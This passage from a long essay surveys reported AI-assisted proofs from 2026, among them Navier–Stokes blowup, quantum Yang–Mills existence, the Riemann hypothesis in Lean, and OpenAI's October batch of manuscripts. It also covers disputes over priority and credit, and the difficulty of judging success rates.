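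The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group into new prompts. The groups resemble FunSearch's islands, except that these agents exchanged unfinished arguments in words instead of scored programs.

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean. Work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

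Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, including about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. The internal model's actual cost is unknown.

OpenAI's account does not compare teams of different sizes, so it is hard to tell how much the team contributed and how much the stronger model did. The Euler result suggests that 100 agents could already do high-quality research. In the AlphaProof Nexus experiments, a better language model mattered more than a more elaborate system. People also steered the run by dividing up the versions of the problem, moving agents and passing on ideas.

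### Two accounts of priority

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge had worked on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme for about a year with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they obtained blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had a Lean proof by 22 August and planned to spend several weeks making the argument readable.

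Late on 7 September they released that result and two others, on flow through porous material and on fluids driven by differences in density. Buckmaster apologized for the quality of the papers and said that outside events had forced them to publish early. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about 12 hours later.

Buckmaster objects that OpenAI began only after hearing about his work with Alpöge. He became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof, like theirs, used a force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* quotes him as saying that "almost nobody else I know of was working on it." He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster says that OpenAI told him its model had not looked up user data, but did not answer when he asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions.

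Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* also reports a dispute about authorship. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI offered to let him write the Navier–Stokes paper alone, with an acknowledgement that its model had solved the problem, and that Bubeck wanted to exclude Alpöge, who works for a competitor. According to the article, OpenAI denied all the allegations.

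OpenAI agrees that it began its effort because its researchers had heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They only later connected the rumour with Alpöge and Buckmaster. The company says it contacted the pair on 6 September, after completing its own proof, to offer a joint announcement. It recognizes their priority on the Euler equations with a force and does not intend to claim the Clay prize.

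OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. It also says that the proofs differ significantly.

The public evidence does not settle this question. OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem without a force, which is more than Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved, so they did not simply finish the pair's drafts. OpenAI had also assigned groups to all four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, two of which allow a force. But neither fact shows what was in the training data. This uncertainty is a problem for researchers, who can't know whether unpublished ideas they enter into a company's tools will help a competitor.

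OpenAI's reliance on published work is clearer. Riehl (2026) noticed that the first version of OpenAI's paper did not cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI replaced it the same day with a version one page longer.

### Blowup without a force

The September proof includes an outside force, which most specialists leave out of the Navier–Stokes equations, so some could regard it as exploiting a loophole. Scientific American wrote at the time that it was unclear whether anyone could extend the method to remove the force.

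On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no external force. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they used AI heavily and formalized the proof in Lean. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a readable proof of the same result for the Euler equations. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared at the same time.

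The Navier–Stokes proof uses a computer to build an approximate solution rather than extending the September construction. This solution is discretely self-similar, meaning that it repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales as the singularity approaches. The proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. A much simpler argument of this kind shows that 2 has a square root near 1.414. Since 1.414² is slightly less than 2 and 1.415² is slightly more, some number between 1.414 and 1.415 has a square of exactly 2.

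Tao describes this as one of the routes mathematicians expected to work. He finds the general strategy clear but says the paper needs more work to become a properly written proof.

### What near-simultaneous discovery shows

The two groups reached their September results at about the same time, which shows that this programme had come within reach of people working with the models of 2026. The timing is much weaker evidence that people could have reached the results without those models. Independent discovery at about the same time usually supports that conclusion, but here both groups used AI, both built on published work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI started because of a rumour.

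The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a Millennium Prize problem was false, but it was still useful to OpenAI because it suggested that such problems were worth an expensive attempt. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can be enough to prompt someone to search for it with agents.

People might have been able to prove the forced theorem without AI, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already produced singularities with rough forces, and the main remaining task was to make the force smooth. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that "it would have been nice to do this ourselves". But two capable mathematicians with good AI tools had made slow progress for most of a year, so the last step was far from routine.

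A fair comparison would also account for effort. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours amount to about 100 years of continuous work. Specialists have certainly spent more time than that on the Navier–Stokes equations since 1934, but very few of them worked on this programme, and nobody knows what 100 specialists could have done with it in a year.

There is stronger evidence that people needed AI's help for the theorem without a force. Many researchers had followed the numerical route since 2013, with computers and a clear idea of what they were looking for, but had not completed it for Navier–Stokes.

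### The existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory is the basis of physicists' account of the strong nuclear force, which holds quarks together inside protons and neutrons. *Yang-Mills Exists*, a 2026 post on the physics blog 4gravitons, traces this type of theory to a 1954 paper by Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills. The pure version contains only the carriers of the force and no quarks.

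Physicists have used Yang–Mills theory successfully for decades, but mathematicians did not know whether its quantum version was well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). In principle, a calculation in the theory averages over every possible arrangement of a field. Because the field has a value at infinitely many points, it is not obvious that this average is well defined. One standard approach replaces space and time with a grid, on which the average is well defined, and then shrinks the grid spacing to zero. An existence proof has to produce a nontrivial theory in continuous space and time with the properties physicists require.

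OpenAI's proof does this for pure Yang–Mills theory. The second part of the Millennium Prize problem, the mass gap, is still open. Waves in the classical theory can have arbitrarily little energy, but physicists expect a minimum in the quantum theory, so that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. Computer simulations support this expectation.

According to *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026), OpenAI's model wrote the Yang–Mills proof on 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement. By 18 September it had written a broader proof that includes quarks, and formal verification was complete on 16 October.

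#### What the committee accepted

After the September dispute, OpenAI changed how it released results. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its AI-written manuscripts as a form of raw research data and says it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for them. David Gross, a Nobel laureate, chaired the group for Yang–Mills, whose other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had co-written the official description of the prize problem.

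*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 3 November 2026) explained that the committee first checked whether the definitions in the Lean file matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Nine days later, *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (Antipov, 2026) reported that nobody could yet fully follow the proof.

On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was initially "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Lean had verified the theorem, but a different theory might also have satisfied it. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

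The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on. The unit distance and Navier–Stokes papers had drawn similar complaints. Poor citation makes novelty hard to judge, because readers must work out which ideas came from the model and which from the literature.

Some physicists had objected to the committee's decision to withhold the proofs while it checked them. The committee still thought a short delay was useful, but concluded that the physics community should set such a policy through open discussion. So on 25 November it released all remaining material, including proofs it had not assessed. Its acceptance covers pure Yang–Mills theory, not OpenAI's broader results about quarks and the Standard Model of particle physics.

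### The criteria applied to the results from teams of agents

The September Navier–Stokes theorem is highly significant. Its combination of a shrinking vortex with supporting pulses appears to be new, although its strategy owes much to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The theorem falls just short of a discovery leap because so few people had tried their programme that the last step may have been within human reach.

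The November theorem has a stronger claim. Its strategy was already known, but nobody had found a solution that made it work, despite years of searching with ordinary computers. The theorem also answers the question in the form that most specialists care about. Experts have had only two weeks to study it, so it is too early to know how much others will build on it, as is also the case with VP ≠ VNP.

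The Yang–Mills proof does well on human-unreachability. Mathematical physicists had constructed interacting quantum theories in two and three dimensions by the 1970s, but failed for decades to construct one in four. The proof is clearly significant even without the mass gap. Its novelty will remain uncertain until specialists have traced the uncredited work and established how much the model added, so the proof does not yet qualify as a discovery leap.

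## The Riemann hypothesis and a proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026, the same day as the Navier–Stokes theorem without a force, Levent Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is another of the Millennium Prize Problems. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper explaining it. The Lean community confirmed within a day that it was correct, but nobody could yet explain it from beginning to end.

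### Counting primes

Primes become rarer among larger numbers. Near a large number *x*, about one number in log *x* is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Adding up these proportions for all the numbers up to *x* gives an estimate of how many of them are prime.

| *x* | Primes up to *x* | Estimate | Error | √*x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78,498 | 78,628 | 130 | 1,000 |
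| 1 billion | 50,847,534 | 50,849,235 | 1,701 | 31,623 |
| 1 trillion | 37,607,912,018 | 37,607,950,281 | 38,263 | 1,000,000 |

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error is less than √*x* × log *x*/(8π) for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. When *x* is a billion, this limit is about 26,000. Conversely, if the error never grows much faster than √*x*, the hypothesis is true. Examples cannot prove the hypothesis, because the error might start to grow faster beyond the range anyone has computed.

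### How the zeros control the error

Riemann studied the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Leonhard Euler had shown that this sum equals the product of 1/(1 − 1/*p*^*s*) over all primes *p*. Riemann extended the function to complex values of *s* and found that its zeros, where it equals 0, determine the error in the prime count.

The connection is simplest for a weighted count, ψ(*x*), which adds up the von Mangoldt function Λ from the proof of Erdős problem 1196. Each power of a prime *p* up to *x* contributes log *p*. Apart from small corrections,

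ψ(*x*) = *x* − Σ *x*^ρ/ρ,

where the sum has one term for every zero ρ whose real part is between 0 and 1. Here *x* is the estimate and the sum is the error. A zero with real part β contributes a wave whose height grows like *x*^β. When *x* is 10^24, that means roughly 10^12 for a real part of 1/2 and 10^21 for a real part of 7/8.

The zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. The error is therefore smallest if the Riemann hypothesis is true, meaning that all these zeros have real part 1/2.

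### The 7/8 theorem

In 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de La Vallée Poussin proved that no zero has real part 1. Mathematicians later ruled out zeros in a region just to the left of the line with real part 1, but the region's width shrinks to nothing as the imaginary part grows, so they could not exclude zeros with a real part of 0.999999. *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) discusses the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker conjecture that the zeros stay a fixed distance away from that line.

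In August 2026, Claude had made a different kind of progress by raising the share of zeros proven to have real part 1/2 from just over two-fifths to more than two-thirds. According to Anthropic, this was an unintended by-product of a request to prove the hypothesis itself. Other researchers soon found a new proof and raised the figure to 67.35%, in papers cited by *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026). These results don't rule out exceptions among the remaining zeros, and a single exception would disprove the hypothesis.

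OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the proof draws on techniques that Alexander Dunn and other mathematicians developed. Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that experts had worked through the argument by 19 October and that one called its implications "staggering".

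Terence Tao called the theorem the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years". TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that he also predicted people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050. Alpöge released his proof the following month.

### What Alpöge released

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes an archive of 175,187 files with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. It ends with five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four state the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions. These are series like the zeta function, but with a repeating pattern of coefficients. For example, in

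1 − 1/3^*s* + 1/5^*s* − 1/7^*s* + …,

the sign depends on whether a number leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The zeros of this function control how evenly the primes divide between the two remainders.

Of the primes up to 100, 11 leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and 13 leave remainder 3. Pafnuty Chebyshev claimed in 1853 that, in a certain weighted count, remainder 3 leads by an amount that grows without limit. G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and Edmund Landau later showed that this claim is equivalent to the generalized hypothesis for this one function, so Alpöge's theorem proves Chebyshev's claim. *On the Fujii conjectures* (2026), which concerns generalizations of the claim, cites the proof. Mathematicians also use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for much broader families of functions, which the Lean theorems do not cover.

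Alpöge wrote in a four-page announcement that a prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages and was not fit to publish. Three days later he said the figure was a joke and that he had deliberately lengthened the text. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages.

### Alpöge's account of the work

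According to the announcement, the work ran from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge chose the strategy, which was to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a comparable situation involving the primes. Claude then suggested the decisive step and, by Alpöge's account, was far ahead of him by the end. The later stages rely on automorphic forms, a subject in which he says he has little expertise, and he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

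This is one person's account, and Claude compiled the timeline. Even so, it describes a different way of working from OpenAI's October release, in which most results came from a single prompt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that draws this contrast.

The number theorist Frank Calegari, who writes the blog Persiflage, says in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that Alpöge is perhaps the person most adept at using AI to prove new theorems. Calegari cannot tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power.

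### How the argument works

The argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's method for counting solutions to equations modulo a prime, a setting where mathematicians proved a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis long ago. Suppose *f* is a cubic polynomial with three distinct roots, and we want to count the values of *x* for which *f*(*x*) is a nonzero square modulo 101. Every such *x* is a root of *f*(*x*)^50 − 1, which has degree 150 and so has at most 150 roots. This bound is useless because there are only 101 values of *x*.

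Stepanov solved this by building polynomials that vanish many times at each of these points. If a polynomial of degree *d* vanishes *m* times at each of *N* points, then *N* is at most *d*/*m*. A well-chosen polynomial lowers this limit to about half of the values, plus an error of order √101. The true number is always between 39 and 60.

Repeated vanishing, or multiplicity, involves derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. For decades this was one of the obstacles to using such methods on the original hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with theta lifts. A theta lift converts an automorphic form, a function with a very large set of symmetries, into another one with a different set. Each lift takes the place of one more order of vanishing. Claude suggested using about √*X* lifts in a row for a sum over primes up to *X*. When *X* is a million,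 that is about 1,000 lifts.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the whole argument into three stages:

1. **An upper limit on a sum over primes.** Add up Λ(*n*)(*y*/*n* − 1) for all *n* up to *y*, and subtract *y* log *y* − (1 + γ)*y*, where γ is about 0.577. Call the result *G*(*y*). When *y* is 10, the sum is about 9.11 and the formula gives 7.25, so *G*(10) is about 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, *G*(*y*) stays within about 0.046√*y* of log 2π, or 1.84. The theta lifts show that certain combinations of sums like *G* never rise much above √*y* throughout some very long ranges, such as from 10^10 to 10^15. Such ranges exist as far out as desired.
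2. **No zeros to the right.** A zero with a real part above 1/2 would add a wave that grows faster than this limit. The combinations have positive weights, which prevent the zero's contributions from cancelling. High derivatives, chosen to focus on the right ranges, would then detect the zero and contradict the limit.
3. **No zeros to the left.** Zeros to the left of 1/2 would have partners to the right, which the second stage has ruled out.

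The last two stages use well-understood analysis, so nearly all the difficulty is in proving the upper limit. That part also uses Galois representations, which describe the symmetries of number systems, and Iwasawa theory, which studies infinite towers of number systems. After a first look, Tao thought the proof used the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with automorphic forms.

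### Checking 17 million lines

Because Lean's kernel checks every step, nobody had to understand the proof to confirm it. The remaining risks were a wrong formal statement and a faulty checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the archive and obtained the same exported proof.

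Several independently written checkers accepted this export. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the communities' statement of "full confidence". Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who documented many of the checks, put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero".

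Another check avoids relying on a formal definition of the zeta function. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the divisors of *n* add up to less than *e*^γ × *n* × log log *n*. For 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an earlier formalization to prove this inequality in Lean. Its statement is much easier to read because it uses only divisors and logarithms.

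### Shorter and more readable versions

Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by removing everything that the final theorems did not use, but this cut the code by only about 8%, and the result did not compile. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic researchers released a version they rewrote with Claude. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful machine, while an ordinary computer could compile the new version in one to two hours.

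The rewrite has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and an edition of about 300,000 lines with explanations for human readers. Both prove the same five theorems. Rubinstein checked the compact edition with six kernels, and all accepted it.

He also wrote a 265-page guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide presents the argument for the zeta function in the style of classical number theory. It reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses without proving it, and relies on the Lean proof for the rest. Another mathematician, Zhang, circulated a preliminary note on the proof in November. As of 25 November, the proof still had no complete exposition and no recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

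Any prose version of the proof will need its own check. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem does not follow the accompanying written proof.

### Earlier proofs that only computers could check

Mathematicians had argued about unreadable proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that neighbouring regions have different colours. They showed that a smallest counterexample must contain at least one arrangement from a long list, and used a computer to show that it could not contain any of them.

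The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no solution of *a*² + *b*² = *c*² has all three numbers in the same colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not from 1 to 7,825.

| Theorem | Year | Size of the part for computers | Later reduction |
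|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem | 1976 | More than 1,400 arrangements, over 1,000 hours of computing | 633 arrangements in 1997 |
| Boolean Pythagorean triples | 2016 | About 200 terabytes | 68 gigabytes when compressed |
| Riemann hypothesis | 2026 | About 17 million lines of Lean | About 76,000 lines five days later |

These sizes measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which proof is more difficult. The proofs differ more in how well people understood them. Appel, Haken, Heule and his colleagues knew how their arguments worked and used a computer to check a huge number of similar cases. The steps in the Riemann hypothesis proof are not repetitions of one simple test, and mathematicians had a verified proof before any of them understood its method.

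### Length and depth

A proof may be unreadable because it is badly written or because its ideas are too difficult for people. Most of the Riemann proof's original length did not come from difficult ideas. The compact edition proves the same theorems in less than 0.5% of the length, and Alpöge expected most of the original to be unnecessary.

Gaps in Mathlib explain some of the rest. Jay reports that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the original proof, and that the remainder builds tools for it, including established theories that nobody had formalized. A paper could cite those theories in a few lines. If the figure applies to lines of code, the final argument still runs to over a million lines, more than ten times the size of the entire compact edition, so it must also have been very long-winded.

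A short proof can also be hard to read. Anthropic's researchers wrote the compact edition to use as little code as possible. The readable edition has a clearer structure but about four times as much code, not counting its explanations. The rewriting is only weak evidence that people can follow the ideas, since Claude did part of it. Rubinstein's guide is better evidence, because it shows that a number theorist can follow the overall plan and the classical analysis. The 13 unproved hypotheses mark the part that he has not yet put into ordinary mathematical terms.

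### Whether a proof without understanding is progress

Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Calegari disagrees. He thinks this objection belongs to a time when authors had to understand a proof to produce it, and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. He compares Alpöge to someone who finds a book in an enormous library and lets everyone read it, but later conceded that the comparison gives Alpöge too little credit.

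Calegari also tells students that understanding is the goal, and that mathematics is not a race to press a button first. He ended his post with "Now the work on RH can begin." Scott Aaronson likewise expects mathematicians to want more than the code, and thinks extracting its ideas will take years.

Hales gives more weight to the reliability of mathematics, because science and civilization depend on it. By that standard, the theorem was useful as soon as the checks finished. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. With the proof, those that need only the hypotheses in Alpöge's five theorems become unconditional, whether or not anyone knows why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

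Mathematicians already accept some human proofs that few people, if any, can follow as a whole. A commenter on Calegari's post pointed to the classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages and which the commenter says nobody understands in full. The comparison is imperfect, because specialists wrote and understood each part as they went along.

Both views are reasonable, because a proof can provide certainty before it provides understanding. Certainty about the Riemann hypothesis is progress, but number theorists have yet to learn most of what they hoped to learn from a proof.

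### The criteria applied to the Riemann hypothesis

The 7/8 theorem is a discovery leap. It builds on existing techniques, but nobody had excluded zeros from a fixed strip of any width in the 130 years since the theorem of Hadamard and de La Vallée Poussin. Experts valued it immediately. Alpöge also built on the October release, since he recognized one of its arguments as a form of Stepanov's method without multiplicity.

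The full proof is also a discovery leap, and a larger one. Its key idea appears to be new, because mathematicians had long looked for a working substitute for multiplicity among the whole numbers without finding one. This judgement relies heavily on Alpöge's account for now, and specialists may yet find closer precedents. The theorem is clearly significant, since it belongs in Epoch AI's highest tier and other researchers can use it without waiting for an explanation.

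The evidence that humans could not have reached this proof without AI is also very strong. Generations of leading mathematicians had attempted the problem, while Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks. Alpöge's guidance was important, but he had planned to work on the hypothesis since he was a student and did not expect to be ready for decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adds that people had named this problem in advance as a test of AI. This makes it hard to argue that AI merely happened to solve a famous problem that was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky also says that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters expected one in 2035.

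A successful human proof would weaken this case. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the generalized hypothesis for years without AI. Readers reported problems within hours, and Masullo says the draft is far from ready.

The strongest sense of human-unreachability, in which people cannot follow an answer even after seeing it, probably does not apply. Experts understood the 7/8 theorem within weeks. The full proof uses theories that people created, and its outline already fits on a page. Only the argument for the upper limit is still hard to understand, and two weeks is too short to conclude that it always will be.

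## Hundreds of results at once: success rates, costs and controlled tests

Alpöge and Claude spent about six weeks on a single famous problem. The month before, OpenAI had published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to a model. A release of that size can help show how often a model succeeds and what each success costs. Individual theorems cannot show this, because companies choose which ones to announce.

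### Why announced successes can mislead

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) objected that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability does not come from controlled experiments. Companies and users announce successes but not failures, and often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much people helped, and how much of the answer was already in the literature.

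Unreported failures make a model look more reliable than it is. A model with a 1% chance of solving any given problem will solve about ten out of 1,000, and a reader who hears only about those ten may assume that it solves most of the problems it tries.

Repeated attempts at one problem can also hide the cost of a proof. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. At $100 per attempt, the search costs $100,000, but the finished proof looks the same as one found on the first attempt.

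Human guidance is harder to measure because a person can contribute a crucial idea without writing any of the proof. For the unit distance conjecture, a prompt that merely suggested looking for a counterexample would have removed one of the main obstacles. People can also easily mistake a proof already in the literature for a new one, as they did with the ten Erdős "solutions" of October 2025.

Adamczewski and Bloom add in *FrontierMath Erdős* that companies rarely test different models on the same problems, so outsiders cannot tell which model is best or when models first became able to solve a given problem.

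### Ten results in August

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. They included new limits on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space, a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about groups, and solutions to Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each.

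That figure leaves out any problems the model failed to solve, and without the number of failures, nobody could calculate a success rate. Willison (2026) noticed the omission on the day of the announcement, though he took the $2,000 to be the cost of each problem.

Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University also soon complained that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI presented it as new. Another of the ten results shows that some groups are not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a certain way. Its main step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that OpenAI originally said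 the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, and later corrected this.

The complaints suggest that two of the most exciting results recombined recent ideas, and that people had been making progress on both problems. They do not affect the theorems, which have Lean proofs.

### The October release

When OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, it answered some of these objections by reporting the number of problems attempted and estimating the computing used. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. The table combines the company's counts with those in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

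| Item | Count |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 |
| Fully solved | 63%, or about 234 |
| Solved in special cases | 27%, or about 100 |
| Results that are counterexamples | 78 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn | 3 |
| Other manuscripts repaired by 10 October | 14 |

Sources disagree about how much of this Lean has checked. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that Lean has checked 300 main results from the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals. That is 42% of the manuscripts, not of the 372 problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* estimates that about a third of the results came with formal proofs. Kevin Buzzard found that some Lean files prove something other than the paper's headline result, and neither figure accounts for this.

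The three withdrawals came within a day of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error broke an argument in one manuscript, and that the other two relied on a construction from it. Leech and colleagues consider the 14 repairs normal for research at this level. The withdrawals and repairs affected 2.4% of the manuscripts, but this was counted after only four days, when few people could have read much of the collection.

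Tao had predicted this problem in August. He expected AI to produce proofs faster than people could check, explain or referee them, and called this a shift from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance".

OpenAI says that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The 7/8 theorem about the zeta function was an exception, and probably took much more computing. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning, so outsiders cannot check how much help the other prompts contained.

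Some reactions came from people whose own methods the model had used. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique of his that replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. He found it in two "deeply creative" solutions to problems he considered as far apart as they could be. Applying a specialist's technique where the specialist had not thought to use it is still recombination, but a kind that surprises experts.

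In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. One is an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but its improvement on the usual running time is far too small to matter in practice. He expected some of the ideas to have practical value once mathematicians understood them.

### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals

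One of the most important results in the October release concerns a problem David Hilbert posed in 1900. He asked for an algorithm that could decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such algorithm exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson.

The same question about rational solutions remained open. An equation such as 2*x* = 1 has a rational solution but no whole-number one, so the two questions are different, and the 1970 theorem does not rule out an algorithm for rational solutions.

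Mathematicians had hoped to connect the two questions by finding an equation that picks out the whole numbers (including negative ones) among the rationals. A simpler case shows what this means. A rational number *t* is zero or positive exactly when

*t* = *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*²

has a solution in rational numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. This equation therefore picks out the rationals that are not negative.

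Suppose some other equation had rational solutions exactly when *t* was a whole number. Adding a copy of it to one of Hilbert's original equations for each unknown would force the unknowns to be whole numbers. An algorithm for rational solutions could then solve the combined system and so answer Hilbert's original question, which is impossible. Sun (2026), in *48 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, notes that Jochen Koenigsmann found an equation, published in 2016, that picks out the rationals that are *not* whole numbers. That equation does not help, because the argument has to force the unknowns to be whole numbers.

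OpenAI's 62-page proof shows that no algorithm exists, and it does so without finding such an equation. *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* (2026) lists elliptic curves and heights (measures of how complicated a rational point is) among its tools. The proof also depends on two other new manuscripts from the same release. One is about elliptic curves, and the other connects Galois representations with modular forms, which are functions with many symmetries. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed either manuscript.

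Other mathematicians began building on the theorem within weeks. Sun proved that no algorithm works even for equations with at most 48 unknowns, and a newer title of the paper gives 38. He had earlier shown that 11 unknowns are enough to rule out an algorithm for whole-number solutions. *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* extends the result to number systems that include √2, √3 or √6. *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields* (2026) and *Why should $\mathbb{Z}$ be Diophantine in $\mathbb{Q}$?* (2026) also cite all three OpenAI manuscripts.

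*$\mathbb Z$ is diophantine over $\mathbb Q$ with 26 unknowns* (2026) gives the equation that OpenAI's proof avoided. The equation uses 26 additional unknowns, or 16 if the *abc* conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers, is true.

This activity shows that specialists value the theorem and are willing to rely on it. It is weaker evidence that the proof is correct, because any error in the theorem would also affect the papers that build on it. The 26-unknown equation could be a better check because, combined with Matiyasevich's theorem, it would prove the result by a separate route if its own proof does not depend on the same manuscripts.

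### FrontierMath Erdős

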